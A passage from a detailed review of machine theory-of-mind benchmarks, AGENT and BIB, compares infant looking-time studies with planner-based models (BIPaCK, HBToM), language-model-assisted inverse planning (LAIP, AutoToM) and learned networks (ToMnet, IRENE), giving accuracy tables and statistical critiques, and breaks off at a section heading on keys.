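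To check the answers, Shu and colleagues recruited 300 adults online and showed them a quarter of the test trials. Ten people rated each video for surprise on a scale from 0 to 100, and nobody saw both endings of the same trial. The average rating was higher for the surprising video in every pair, so the adults as a group scored 100%. A single adult's estimated accuracy was 91% overall and 82% on the trade-off trials in which both objects were equally easy to reach. "Human level" on AGENT could therefore mean 91% or 100%, depending on whether a model has to match a typical person or the average of ten.

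Shu and colleagues warn that training a model from scratch on AGENT alone will not work. They suggest that a model needs additional knowledge, either from its architecture or from other data. So neither benchmark was designed to test what a network could learn with unlimited experience.

Neither benchmark covers false beliefs. A 2024 follow-up to BIB, *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention*, extends the approach toward testing them.

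### How 11-month-olds did on BIB

In a workshop version of their paper, Gandhi and colleagues reported that 11-month-olds in a pilot study succeeded on BIB while neural networks failed. The full results, which Stojnić and colleagues published in 2023, are more mixed.

The babies watched on Zoom, and their caretakers kept their eyes closed to avoid influencing them. Each video froze when the agent reached an object, and the last frame stayed up for a minute or until the baby looked away for two seconds, whichever came first. The experimenter who timed the looking did not know which ending was on the screen.

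The first experiment tested 26 infants on two tasks, with 24 sessions for each. The second, which Stojnić and colleagues preregistered, tested 58 infants in 288 sessions. It had six tasks because it treated efficient and inefficient agents separately, and 32 of the infants completed all six. The infants had no background training, only the eight familiarization trials in each task.

The table gives the results of the second experiment. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if infants in general had no preference for either ending. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below .05.

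| Task | Sessions | p | Ending that infants looked at longer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal-directed (BIB's preference task) | 48 | .049 | Unexpected |
| Multi-agent | 49 | .071 | Expected, but not significantly |
| Inaccessible goal | 47 | .891 | No clear difference |
| Efficient agent | 47 | .008 | Unexpected |
| Inefficient agent | 49 | .119 | Unexpected, but not significantly |
| Instrumental action | 48 | .853 | No clear difference |

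Infants succeeded on two of the six tasks. Over all six together, they did not look significantly longer at unexpected endings (p = .133).

The goal-directed result is barely significant and comes from one of six tests, so it would be weak evidence by itself. But the first experiment found the same effect (p = .040), and the result agrees with many earlier studies of reaching hands. The efficient-agent result is stronger. Babies' success on either task is also impressive because they saw only faceless shapes on an overhead map, while most earlier studies gave them richer signs that something was an agent.

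The first experiment's efficient-agent result contains a misprint. Both the journal and the accepted manuscript give F = 2.60 and p = .016, but with 24 infants an F of 2.60 corresponds to a p of about .12, which is not significant. A t of 2.60 does give p = .016, so Stojnić and colleagues probably printed t in place of F. The correct F would then be 6.76, since F is the square of t in this kind of comparison. The misprint matters little because the larger second experiment found the effect again.

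### Explaining the other four results

Stojnić and colleagues suggest a different reason for each failure. In the multi-agent task, the newcomer appeared only in the expected ending, so babies may have looked longer at that ending simply because someone new was in it. Earlier studies avoided this by showing the newcomer in both endings. The explanation is convincing, but it means that the task shown to the babies could not reveal whether they tie preferences to particular agents.

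In the inaccessible-goal task, the walls moved between familiarization and test. Infants may have taken the new layout for a different place and dropped their expectations about what the agent wanted. Or the newly enclosed object itself may have surprised them, which would have made them look longer at the expected ending.

The instrumental task depends on a key that no baby had used. Infants in earlier studies had understood familiar tools, such as a cloth that someone pulls to bring a toy closer, or unfamiliar ones that they had first tried. In an earlier preprint, Stojnić and colleagues also split the infants by how much their looking time had fallen during familiarization. The 21 whose looking time had dropped by half looked longer when the agent went for the unnecessary key (7.1 seconds against 5.3). The other 27 tended to do the opposite (8.8 against 10.0). Perhaps those 27 needed more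 time to take in a complicated scene. But the researchers made this split after seeing the data, and it made no significant difference in the other tasks.

All these explanations came after the results, so they are hypotheses for new experiments to test. In 2021, Gandhi and colleagues had raised another possibility, that infants too might benefit from background training, but nobody had tried it.

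The inefficient-agent task matters most for the rational-agent prior. The babies saw an agent make pointless detours, and then saw it take either an efficient or an inefficient path in a test scene. Their preference for the inefficient ending was not significant, but that alone doesn't show that they had stopped expecting efficiency from this agent. To conclude that they treated the two agents differently, researchers must test whether the size of the effect differs between the two tasks, which statisticians call a test for an interaction. Stojnić and colleagues found no significant interaction (p = .484).

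They conclude from this that infants expect efficiency by default, even from an agent that has been inefficient, but the evidence is too weak. Failing to find a difference between two effects does not show that they are equal, especially with fewer than 50 babies in each task, and the direct test of the default expectation was not significant either. In the preprint, Stojnić and colleagues had predicted that infants would have no expectation about the inefficient agent, and they described the results as mixed.

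They also reported that the order of the two tasks seemed to matter. The table shows how much longer infants looked at the inefficient path than at the efficient one.

| Task seen first | Extra looking, efficient agent | Extra looking, inefficient agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Efficient agent (23 infants) | 3.6 s | 0.4 s |
| Inefficient agent (22 infants) | 1.5 s | 2.7 s |

Stojnić and colleagues suggest that seeing the efficient agent first helped babies tell the two apart. But in both groups the effect was larger in whichever task came first, so the babies may simply have reacted less the second time they saw such similar videos. The researchers had not planned this analysis either.

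The best support for a default expectation is still Liu and Spelke's experiment with pointless jumps, in which six-month-olds expected efficiency only when a real barrier was in the way. If the older infants followed the same pattern, a new obstacle in the test scene should have made a difference. The preprint reports no difference (p = .872), but with so few babies, the experiment could easily have missed a real one.

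### Passing the test and matching the babies

A model with a perfect score on BIB would behave differently from these infants, because it would make several distinctions they did not make, and would make them every time. Gandhi and colleagues recognized part of this problem in 2021, noting that no measure puts infants' performance at 100%. Infant researchers compare average looking times across a group, whereas a model has to get individual pairs right.

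If the differences in looking time follow a bell curve, the infants' statistics imply that roughly 66% of the babies looked longer at the unexpected ending in the efficient-agent task, and roughly 61% did in the goal-directed task. Some of the networks that Gandhi and colleagues tested scored about 99% on a version of the efficiency task. Babies also look away when they are tired or bored, so 61% is quite normal for an infant, though it would be unimpressive for a model. The networks' higher scores therefore do not mean that they understand efficiency better than a baby does.

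Stojnić and colleagues also measured how closely three networks resembled the infants by putting looking times and prediction errors on a common scale and calculating the typical distance between them over the six tasks. The closest network was 0.297 away, while a hypothetical model that was never surprised was 0.143 away. A system could therefore come close to the infants on this measure by having no expectations, because the infants' average reactions were small. A model that passed every task decisively would probably be further from the infants than the hypothetical one.

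The two standards diverge sharply on the inefficient agent. Under BIB's answer key, a detour should be more surprising from an agent that used to be efficient than from one that never was. An infant who expects efficiency by default, as Stojnić and colleagues describe, would be equally surprised by both and would score 50%. In 2021, Gandhi and colleagues criticized their own networks for predicting efficient actions even from agents that had been inefficient. In 2023, Stojnić and colleagues criticized networks of the same design for failing to predict such actions, because infants expect efficiency from these agents.

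The babies' responses matched the answer key on the goal-directed and efficient-agent tasks, so a network that fails either one lacks something that 11-month-olds have demonstrated. These babies did not pass the other tasks, though a network that fails one of those may still fall short of infants who watched clearer displays in earlier studies.

AGENT has a more settled standard because adults agreed with its answers, but a low score shows only that a model falls short of adults. Shu and colleagues still defend holding machines to human judgement, for a practical reason. Even a machine that could describe an agent's rewards well in some non-human way would need to anticipate how people reason about each other in order to work with them.

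## Tests of models with a rational planner built in

Shu and colleagues tested two models on AGENT, and the one with a built-in planner did better. A year later, another team that included Joshua Tenenbaum built a planner-based model for BIB. Both planner-based models got nearly everything right, which shows that a rational-agent prior can be enough to pass these tests. It is harder to tell from the scores whether a machine needs such a prior, because the designers gave both models a lot of other help.

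### BIPaCK: planning in a simulated scene

The model for AGENT, BIPaCK (Bayesian Inverse Planning and Core Knowledge), combines inverse planning with a physics engine, a program that calculates how solid bodies move. It starts from the true state of everything in the scene, not from the pixels of the animation, and sets up an approximate copy in the physics engine.

The remaining unknowns are how much the agent values each object and how heavily it weighs effort. For any guess about these, the planner can find the path that gives the agent the most reward after subtracting a penalty for effort. BIPaCK gives more weight to guesses whose planned paths are close to what the agent did in the familiarization videos. Then it plans a path for the test scene. Surprise is the distance between this predicted path and the one the agent takes.

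For example, suppose that in a trade-off trial, getting over a medium-sized wall takes the agent 5 units of effort. The agent crosses the wall to reach a cone but gives up at the same wall when a cube is behind it. An efficient planner would do this only if the cone is worth more than 5 units and the cube less than 5. The predicted path therefore leads to the cone when both objects are later equally easy to reach, and a path to the cube ends far from the prediction.

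BIPaCK scored 96% when its training data covered all the scenarios, higher than a single adult, at 91%, but lower than the average of ten adults. It scored 94% both when Shu and colleagues held out one type of trial from training and when they held out a whole scenario. The neural network they tested alongside it fell from 90% to 65% with a trial type held out and to 71% with a scenario held out.

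The held-out tests are much easier on BIPaCK than on a network, so the result is a less clear win for the built-in planner than it appears. The same people wrote the planner and designed all four scenarios. When a scenario is removed from the training data, a network has no examples of it to learn from. BIPaCK's designers still knew about that scenario, and they had already decided that agents have rewards and costs and that walls are solid.

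BIPaCK also assumes that goals are objects, which Shu and colleagues acknowledge is a built-in inductive bias. In AGENT's version of Woodward's experiment, BIPaCK therefore can't wrongly predict that the agent will return to a place instead of an object.

### HBToM: learning what sort of agent this is

*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) describes HBToM, the model for BIB, in enough detail to follow by hand. The model is "hierarchical" because it tracks two levels at once: what the agent wants in this trial, and what sort of agent it is in general.

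1. **Preferences.** Each agent has some probability of choosing each object. HBToM doesn't know these probabilities, so it starts with a flat Dirichlet prior, which treats every possible set of them as equally likely.
2. **Efficiency.** Each agent also has its own beta, the parameter in the Boltzmann rule. HBToM considers five values between 0.2 and 0.8, with a weak initial assumption that the agent tends to be efficient.
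3. **Goal choice.** At the start of a trial, the agent picks a goal according to its preferences. If walls make an object unreachable, HBToM removes it from the list and rescales the remaining probabilities.
4. **Planning.** A search program finds the cheapest route to each possible goal. Every action costs 1, except that a diagonal move costs about 1.4. The Boltzmann rule turns these costs into a probability for each step the agent could take.
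5. **Updating.** After each step, Bayes's rule revises the beliefs about the agent's goal and its beta. HBToM carries these beliefs into the next trial with the same agent.

The range of beta covers quite different agents, though it looks narrow. On open floor, a step directly away from the goal makes the total route two moves longer than a step directly towards it. At beta = 0.8 the agent is about five times as likely to step towards the goal as away from it, and at beta = 0.2 only about one and a half times as likely. If those were the only two options, ten steps straight towards the goal would favour the higher value by about 27 to 1. HBToM can therefore infer a lot about an agent from one short walk. The range also excludes zero, so even the most erratic agent HBToM can represent slightly favours steps towards its goal.

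HBToM then has to turn its beliefs into a judgement about the test trial. It uses three measures of surprise:

- how far its belief about the agent's goal moves during the trial
- how far its belief about the agent's efficiency moves
- how improbable the least expected observation was, compared with the first one in the trial.

The first two measures use total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities. A logistic (S-shaped) function converts each measure into a plausibility between 0 and 1. HBToM multiplies the three plausibilities together, so a trial that is implausible in one respect is treated as implausible overall.

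In an illustrative example that is not from the paper, an agent can go to a red object or a blue one, and it chooses red eight times. With a flat prior, the probability that it chooses red next is the number of red choices plus 1, divided by the number of trials plus 2. That is (8 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 0.9, which leaves 0.1 for blue. For a new agent, the probability is still 0.5 for each object, because HBToM learns about each agent separately.

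| What happens at test | Belief in blue before | Belief in blue after | Shift in goal belief | Plausibility from the goal measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar agent goes to red | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| Familiar agent goes to blue | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| New agent goes to blue | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| Familiar agent goes to blue because walls surround red | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

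(The example treats the agent's goal as certain by the end of each trial. The last column uses the weights that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report. The signs of their printed formula and weights clash, so the table takes the reading in which more surprise means less plausibility.)

The first two rows make up BIB's preference task, the second and third make up the multi-agent task, and the second and fourth make up the inaccessible-goal task. HBToM orders all three pairs correctly after eight observations, with no background training on how agents behave.

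On BIB, HBToM scored 99.7% for preferences, 99.2% for multiple agents, 99.7% for inaccessible goals, 98.5% for instrumental actions and 96.0% for efficiency. Scores across all tasks and subtasks ranged from 94.9% to 99.7%. The lowest was on the version of the wall experiment in which the inefficient path exactly repeats the old detour. HBToM divides BIB's smooth movement into grid squares, and the lost precision may explain part of the shortfall.

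### Does success show that the planner is needed?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attribute these results to the structured prior knowledge in their model, HBToM, and contrast it with the neural networks in the original BIB paper, which failed most of the tasks. HBToM differs from those networks in several ways besides having a built-in planner, so the comparison doesn't show that a machine needs one.

Perception could explain some of HBToM's advantage, because HBToM reads files that list where everything is, while the original networks had to work from video frames. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention a variant that first converts 3D observations into symbols and performed similarly on another version of BIB, though they give no figures for it. But *Neural Reasoning About Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions* (Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling, 2024) describes a network that takes its input from the same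 kind of files and scored only 48.5% on the preference task. Clean input is therefore not enough by itself, and perception probably isn't the main reason for HBToM's success on that task.

A more serious difference is that HBToM's designers specified in advance which moves are possible, that an agent can pick up a key, and that the key removes a barrier. Models tested on BIB were meant to learn these rules from 4,000 training episodes and then apply them to a new arrangement. HBToM's score of 98.5% on instrumental actions shows that it can plan with keys, but it did not have to learn what a key does.

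HBToM's parts also closely match BIB's tasks. It has a preference for each agent, an efficiency for each agent, a rule for unreachable objects and a planner that can use keys. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues designed it after BIB came out and chose the priors with BIB's tasks in mind. This is a reasonable way to solve a benchmark, but it means the tasks test whether the designers implemented these ideas correctly more than whether the model can handle situations nobody planned for.

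### The tuned measure of surprise

Bortoletto and colleagues decline to compare their network with HBToM, objecting that HBToM makes strong assumptions and replaces BIB's prediction error with its own definition of what counts as expected. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues needed examples of unexpected endings to set HBToM's logistic functions. BIB's training episodes have none, so they generated 220 synthetic episodes similar to BIB's test episodes. They fitted four parameters to these episodes and set the other two by hand.

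This tuning goes against the spirit of the benchmark, but adjusting six numbers can have only a limited effect. Pairwise accuracy depends only on which of two endings gets the lower plausibility. In the red and blue example, any rule that makes a bigger shift less plausible puts the endings in the same order, whatever the weights. The weights matter when the measures disagree, for instance if an agent goes to its usual object by a strange route. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues planned to test each measure separately in a later version, and expected that no single one would be enough. Without that test, it's hard to say how much the tuning helped on the harder tasks. I would guess it helped little on preferences, where the gap between HBToM and the networks is widest.

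### What the planner itself adds

The planner contributes little on the preference task. Each trial ends with the agent standing next to an object, so an observer can see what it chose without knowing anything about efficient routes. Counting the choices gives 0.9 for red. HBToM does need its built-in assumptions that goals are objects and that each agent keeps its own preferences, but these are separate from the principle of efficient action.

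The simplest tests of efficiency show no advantage for the planner. HBToM scored 94.9% when a previously efficient agent repeated its old detour, and 97.2% when the agent took an inefficient path that lasted as long as the efficient one. The original networks, which had no planner, scored between 93% and 99.9%. The planner seems to matter more when a barrier blocks the object and the agent has to fetch a key first. HBToM scored 99.7% there and the best original network scored 62.9%, but HBToM also had information about how keys work built in. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't report a test that removes only the planner from HBToM, which would be needed to measure its contribution properly.

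HBToM supports one prediction of the core-knowledge view, that a learner with the right prior needs far less data. It used 220 synthetic episodes, and only to calibrate its judgements of surprise, while the networks had 28,000 background episodes. Botvinick and colleagues would answer that this comparison leaves out the designers' own years of experience. That objection has some force here, because the designers knew what the test would cover. Still, an engineer who needs a working system and already has the relevant knowledge saves a great deal of training by building that knowledge in.

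### An agent that wastes effort

HBToM scored 96.6% on the task that compares efficient with inefficient agents. After an agent has moved efficiently for eight trials, HBToM's probability distribution over the agent's beta is concentrated on high values, and a sudden detour shifts it a long way. If the agent has made pointless detours from the start, the distribution is already concentrated on low values, and another detour barely shifts it. The detour is therefore more surprising from the efficient agent, which matches BIB's answer key.

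The 11-month-olds showed no reliable difference between the two agents. If infants do treat both alike, HBToM passes this task by making a distinction they don't make. It would probably also differ from Liu and Spelke's six-month-olds, who still expected efficiency after watching pointless jumps. HBToM treats efficiency as a trait of the individual agent, so after the same jumps it would predict more wasted effort. A planner-based model that treated wasted effort as specific to one situation might match the infants better, but it could do worse on BIB's task.

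### Handing part of the job to language models

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say the main limitation of their approach is that somebody has to write an approximately correct model of the environment and the agent. This gets harder as scenes become more realistic and goals more complex. A grid with two objects has two possible goals, but a kitchen has hundreds, too many for anyone to list in advance.

One reply is to keep inverse planning and let learned models supply the parts that are hard to write. An early example is BIP-ALM, which Chuanyang Jin and colleagues published in 2024 along with MMToM-QA, a set of questions about people looking for things in an apartment. In one question, Mary opens a cabinet that contains a bag of chips and closes it again, and the model has to judge whether she was trying to get the chips or something else. Someone who wanted the chips would have taken them, so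 inverse planning favours the other goal. BIP-ALM uses a fine-tuned language model to judge how well the person's actions fit each possible goal.

*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that BIP-ALM scored 76.7% on MMToM-QA, while GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model from 2024, scored 44.0% by itself. But BIP-ALM's designers had fixed which mental states the model includes, how it describes the apartment and how a person's beliefs change. These fixed choices limited BIP-ALM to 33.9% on *MuMA-ToM* (2025), a benchmark with questions about the goals and beliefs of people interacting in a household, including their beliefs about each other's goals. LIMP, a hybrid built for that benchmark, scored 76.6%, but it also has a fixed structure and hand-made descriptions of the world, and it never explicitly updates beliefs.

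### Language-model-augmented inverse planning

*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) gives the language model a larger role. In its system, LAIP, the model lists hypotheses about what the agent prefers and estimates how likely each possible action would be under each hypothesis. An ordinary program then applies Bayes's rule to these estimates.

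The main test involves three restaurants in a set of connected rooms. The agent starts where it can see that the Chinese restaurant is open. It walks on until the Japanese restaurant comes into view, then turns round and eats Chinese food. If the Japanese restaurant was closed, the agent probably likes Japanese food best and Chinese second. If it was open, the walk suggests no strong preference.

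There were 20 hypotheses, so a uniform guess would give each one 5%. When the Japanese restaurant was closed, LAIP running on GPT-4o gave the right hypothesis 48.4%. GPT-4o alone gave it 1.2% when prompted for the answer directly and 11.9% with a single prompt to reason step by step. When the restaurant was open, LAIP correctly lowered the probability of the same hypothesis to 0.3%. Over ten such walks, LAIP's answers correlated at .94 with those of an exact Bayesian model. Gelpí and colleagues did not test people on this task, so the evidence that LAIP reasons as people do is indirect and comes from similar experiments.

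They also tried letting the language model do the final calculation instead of the program. Smaller models such as Gemma 2 and Mixtral did much worse this way, but GPT-4o did just as well. So the largest model they tested no longer needed one of the hand-built parts, as the scaling view would predict. Breaking the problem into separate steps still helped GPT-4o a lot.

On MMToM-QA's questions about goals, people scored 74.0%, LAIP with GPT-4 scored 67.5%, a text-only BIP-ALM scored 61.7% and GPT-4 alone scored 34.0%. LAIP's lead over BIP-ALM comes almost entirely from questions in which the person has just updated a belief, where LAIP scored 80.4% and BIP-ALM scored 30.7%. BIP-ALM did much better than LAIP when the person had a false belief, scoring 68.0% to LAIP's 46.6%. BIP-ALM ran on GPT-J, a much smaller language model than GPT-4, so the comparison doesn't show which design is better.

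A good deal of LAIP remains hand-built. In the restaurant tests, the prompt listed the rooms, the permitted moves and what the agent could see from each room, and the experimenters restricted the possible actions. In a more open test, Carol has to guess which food her colleague Alice likes from four meals, three of which Alice chose because of illness or a lack of options. LAIP generated its own hypotheses and assigned 37% probability to two of Alice's true preferences, compared with 5% for direct prompting, which mostly concluded that Alice likes plain food. But the designers still fixed the number of hypotheses at 20 and the number of imagined actions at six. Gelpí and colleagues also warn that a language model may generate stereotyped hypotheses about people, which the calculation would then carry forward.

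### AutoToM: choosing the model automatically

Zhang and colleagues try to automate the choice of which mental states to consider. AutoToM starts with the smallest model that could answer the question, using only the latest moment in the story. A language model proposes possible values for each unknown and estimates the probabilities that connect them, and a program calculates the answer. If the answer is too uncertain, AutoToM adds another mental state or looks further back in the story, and tries again. Each addition carries a small penalty, which keeps the model simple.

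For example, Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop, and a monkey damages them without her knowing. She then starts arranging them in a bouquet, and the question is whether she thinks they are fresh. AutoToM's first model contains the state of the roses, what Kavya observes and what she believes. These variables don't establish whether she noticed the damage, so the model gives a probability of 0.50. AutoToM therefore adds her goal of making a beautiful bouquet and her action of using these roses, which makes sense if she thinks they are fresh.

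The table shows accuracy in percent from an early version of the paper. All the hybrids in it ran on GPT-4o.

| Method | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM | Average over five benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o alone | 44.0 | 63.6 | 63.4 |
| BIP-ALM | 76.7 | 33.9 | not applicable |
| LIMP | not applicable | 76.6 | not applicable |
| AutoToM with a model specified by hand | 79.8 | 84.0 | 82.7 |
| AutoToM choosing its own model | 75.5 | 81.4 | 80.9 |

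Choosing the mental states by hand added less than two points on average, so AutoToM can mostly choose them itself. In the published version, AutoToM averages 82.4%, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o and 73.9% for o3-mini, a small model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. A better language model with no inverse planning therefore closed more than half of the gap between GPT-4o and AutoToM.

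AutoToM still chooses from options that people defined. It can add goals, beliefs, observations and beliefs about other agents' minds, and the links between them follow earlier models of decision-making. Its stopping rule depends on confidence rather than accuracy, so the search can end too early if a simple model gives a wrong answer with high confidence. Zhang and colleagues report that AutoToM sometimes misses a relevant mental state, and that the language model can misjudge probabilities when several hypotheses are similar.

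The rational planner has mostly disappeared from these systems. BIPaCK and HBToM calculate the best route and use it to work out how likely each action is. LAIP and AutoToM get that probability from a language model, which learned from its training data what people tend to do. Engineers still supply the instruction to compare hypotheses about the agent's mind and the calculation for comparing them. This supports building in a method for reasoning about minds, but it fits the scaling view better on the narrower question of whether a machine can learn how goals lead to actions.

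### A simpler successor

*UserHarness* (Qian, Liu and Ji, May 2026) criticizes complex pipelines of this kind and proposes a simpler framework, in which an AI system reconstructs what a user observes, believes, intends and does. Qian and colleagues report up to 95.94% average accuracy on five benchmarks, a relative improvement of more than 15% over existing inference methods. Wizwand's *theory of mind reasoning* leaderboard lists UserHarness at 98.5% on MMToM-QA and 95.9% on MuMA-ToM. Comparing these scores directly with AutoToM's from 2025 would not isolate the effect of the method, because the underlying language models may also differ. The hand-built part is now mainly the breakdown into observations, beliefs, intentions and actions.

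Scores this high leave little room for improvement on these benchmarks, and they may be less informative about how well a system works with people. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* that better results on fixed questions do not always lead to better performance in live interaction. A benchmark question supplies the story and usually a short list of answers, whereas an assistant in someone's kitchen has to decide which of the person's actions matter and what the person might be trying to do.

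## Tests of networks that learn from watching agents

BIPaCK and HBToM have built-in planners. The alternative is to leave the planner out, show a neural network many agents, and see what it learns to expect of them. DeepMind's ToMnet is the best-known system of this kind. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet, Botvinick and colleagues (2018) contrast it with earlier work that relied on hand-crafted models of agents as noisy but rational planners. They wanted a network to learn both the model of agents and the method of inference from scratch.

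### How ToMnet sizes up a stranger

ToMnet watches an agent in a few past episodes on a small grid and then predicts what the same agent will do in a new one. It has three parts, which the researchers train together:

1. The character net turns each past episode into a list of numbers and adds the lists up. The total is the agent's embedding, a summary of what this agent is like.
2. The mental state net does something similar for the current episode so far.
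3. The prediction net combines both summaries with the current scene. It gives a probability for each possible next move and, in some experiments, for each object the agent might take.

The network is trained on many agents but only a few episodes of each, so it has to get better at inferring what a new agent is like from little data. Machine-learning researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn. Rabinowitz and colleagues describe the result in Bayesian terms. The network's weights, which are the same for every agent, act as its prior, and the embedding it computes for each agent acts as the posterior, the belief after seeing the evidence.

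They checked this on a problem simple enough to solve exactly. Each agent chose among five moves (up, down, left, right and stay) at random, with its own fixed probabilities. In one population, most agents made the same move almost every time. In another, they varied their moves much more. The researchers drew each agent's probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, the same family of priors that HBToM's designers wrote in by hand. If an agent has made the same move on all n occasions so far, the probability that it makes that move again is

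(α + n) / (5α + n)

where α is 0.01 for the most habitual population and 3 for the most varied one.

| Population | Before seeing the agent | After one move | After five identical moves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Habitual (α = 0.01) | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Varied (α = 3) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

When ToMnet was trained on 1,000 agents from one population, its predictions for that population came close to the exact answers. On a different population, it made about the same errors as a perfect statistician with the wrong prior. For example, an observer trained on agents that mostly repeat one action would be far too confident after seeing a more varied agent move once. A network trained on a mixture of populations learned to infer which kind of agent it was watching.

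This is good evidence that a network can learn a prior from examples and store it in its weights. This prior was about habits, though, because the agents had no goals. In later experiments, the agents planned routes to objects with a standard algorithm, and ToMnet learned to infer their goals and how they weighed penalties against rewards. Other agents had limited vision, and ToMnet learned to predict that they would sometimes act on false beliefs.

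In the experiment with planned routes, ToMnet had no built-in planner, but a planner had generated all its training data. Training one system on another's output is often called distillation, so ToMnet in effect distilled a planner into its weights. The experiment shows that a network can learn the principle of efficient action, but not that it would learn the principle from data on agents as erratic as people. The method is still in use, and *ToMCAT* (2025) applies it to teams. Its weights encode a prior over kinds of agents, and it updates its estimate of each teammate as that teammate acts.

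Gandhi and colleagues also point out that ToMnet's training and test episodes came from the same distribution. AGENT and BIB were partly a response to this limitation.

### Paths through walls

Shu and colleagues adapted ToMnet for AGENT as ToMnet-G, which receives the position, size and colour of everything in the scene instead of raw video. As the comparison with BIPaCK showed, its average accuracy fell sharply in the held-out tests.

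Even the 90% that ToMnet-G scored with full training is less impressive than it sounds. In the simplest preference trials, which are the closest to Woodward's experiment, both objects are equally easy to reach. ToMnet-G scored only 57% on these, even after training on trials of that type. It scored 100% on two other types of preference trial, in which the agent's less preferred object is also harder to reach. Shu and colleagues explain that the agent in those trials always avoids the harder obstacle, so the network could predict the agent's choice without remembering which object the agent had preferred.

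The held-out tests exposed another shortcut. On trials in which the surprising agent goes straight through a wall, ToMnet-G scored 100% when its training data included that type of trial and 5% when it didn't. Without that training, it almost always rated walking through the wall as less surprising than taking a possible route. A likely reason is that in the other four types, the obstacle disappears, moves aside, shrinks or gains a door, so the agent's new path is always more direct than its old one. A network could learn from this to expect straighter paths, and the path through the wall is the straightest.

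The test that held out the whole efficiency scenario bears most directly on the rational-agent prior. ToMnet-G was trained on the other three scenarios, which contain plenty of agents that take efficient routes. It then scored 35% on the basic wall experiment, so it usually rated the old detour as less surprising than the direct path. It had not learned a principle of efficiency from those routes that it could apply when the wall was missing.

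### The nearer object

Gandhi and colleagues based their three networks for BIB on ToMnet's design. Two learn by behavioural cloning, predicting the agent's next move. The simpler one treats the familiarization trials as an unordered collection of moves, and the other uses a recurrent network to process the moves in order. The third network is also recurrent but predicts the next video frame.

All three networks did very well on the main versions of the wall experiment. On preferences, the simpler cloning network scored 26% and the two recurrent networks about 48%.

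The simpler network's score of 26% on BIB is well below chance, which means that it usually expected the agent to return to the old place. In about 70% of trials, the recurrent networks predicted that the agent would go to the nearer object, whatever it had chosen before.

Gandhi and colleagues found this surprising because the training data included 10,000 episodes about preferences. The objects in those episodes are right beside the agent, so each trial is short, and the researchers suggest that the recurrent networks may not have coped with longer ones. But Stojnić and colleagues report that the recurrent cloning network did about ten times worse than the simpler one on that training task. If it barely learned about preferences in training, its test score is not much evidence of how well it generalizes.

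The efficiency scores are strong evidence that a network can learn to expect short routes without a built-in planner. But efficiency was also the easiest part of BIB for a learner, because 10,000 training episodes show an agent getting around walls to reach a single object. The test changes the walls during an episode but requires the same skill. ToMnet-G failed on AGENT's held-out scenario, which required generalizing much further from training.

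### Three later networks

The next networks also had no planner, and they moved the gap between machines and BIB's answer key without closing it.

Hein and Diepold (2023), in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, tested a video transformer. Transformers use a mechanism called attention to compare every part of the input with every other part, which seemed promising for capturing relations between agents and goals. Comparing every patch of every frame would have taken too much memory, so the network uses only the three patches in each frame that changed most since the previous frame.

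Bortoletto and colleagues built IRENE, the network that reads BIB's files instead of its videos. It turns each frame into a graph, with a node for each thing on the grid and links for relations such as "left of" and "next to". A transformer then summarizes the familiarization trials.

Li and colleagues trained a third network in their follow-up to BIB, *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention*. The network is a transformer that predicts video frames from pixels, and its training data combined BIB's background episodes with their own.

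The table shows pairwise accuracy in percent. "Simple" and "recurrent" are the two cloning networks, and "video" is the recurrent video network.

| BIB task | Simple | Recurrent | Video | Video transformer | IRENE | Li and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preference | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 | 80.8 | 48.5 | 73.7 |
| Multiple agents | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 | 49.2 | 74.9 | 50.2 |
| Inaccessible goal | 76.9 | 81.6 | 74.0 | 85.5 | 85.8 | 78.9 |
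| Efficiency: old detour repeated | 94.0 | 92.8 | 99.2 | 97.5 | 98.1 | 96.0 |
| Efficiency: equal duration | 99.1 | 99.1 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Efficient against inefficient agent | 73.8 | 56.5 | 50.1 | 34.1 | 85.7 | 80.4 |
| Key: no barrier | 98.8 | 98.8 | 99.7 | 97.9 | 78.4 | 97.9 |
| Key: barrier not in the way | 55.2 | 78.2 | 77.0 | 91.9 | 52.4 | 57.3 |
| Key: barrier blocks the object | 47.1 | 56.8 | 62.9 | 64.2 | 83.5 | 21.4 |

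On every task, at least one network reached about 75%, so none of BIB's tasks is clearly out of reach for a learner. But no network did well on all of them. The video transformer gained over 30 points on preferences but remained at chance with multiple agents, while IRENE improved with multiple agents but not on preferences. IRENE also scored highest of the networks when a barrier blocked the object and lowest when there was no barrier.

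Some of these scores depend on how the researchers measured surprise. For the video transformer and IRENE, the table uses the largest error in each video, as Gandhi and colleagues did for their networks. With the average error, the video transformer's scores change little on preferences (82.1%) and multiple agents (49.1%), but its score on blocking barriers rises from 64% to 82%, and IRENE's score on multiple agents falls to 63.6%. Bortoletto and colleagues report IRENE's multiple-agent score as 74.9% in their main table and appendix, but as 79.4% in the table that compares its variants.

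### What the networks learned about keys

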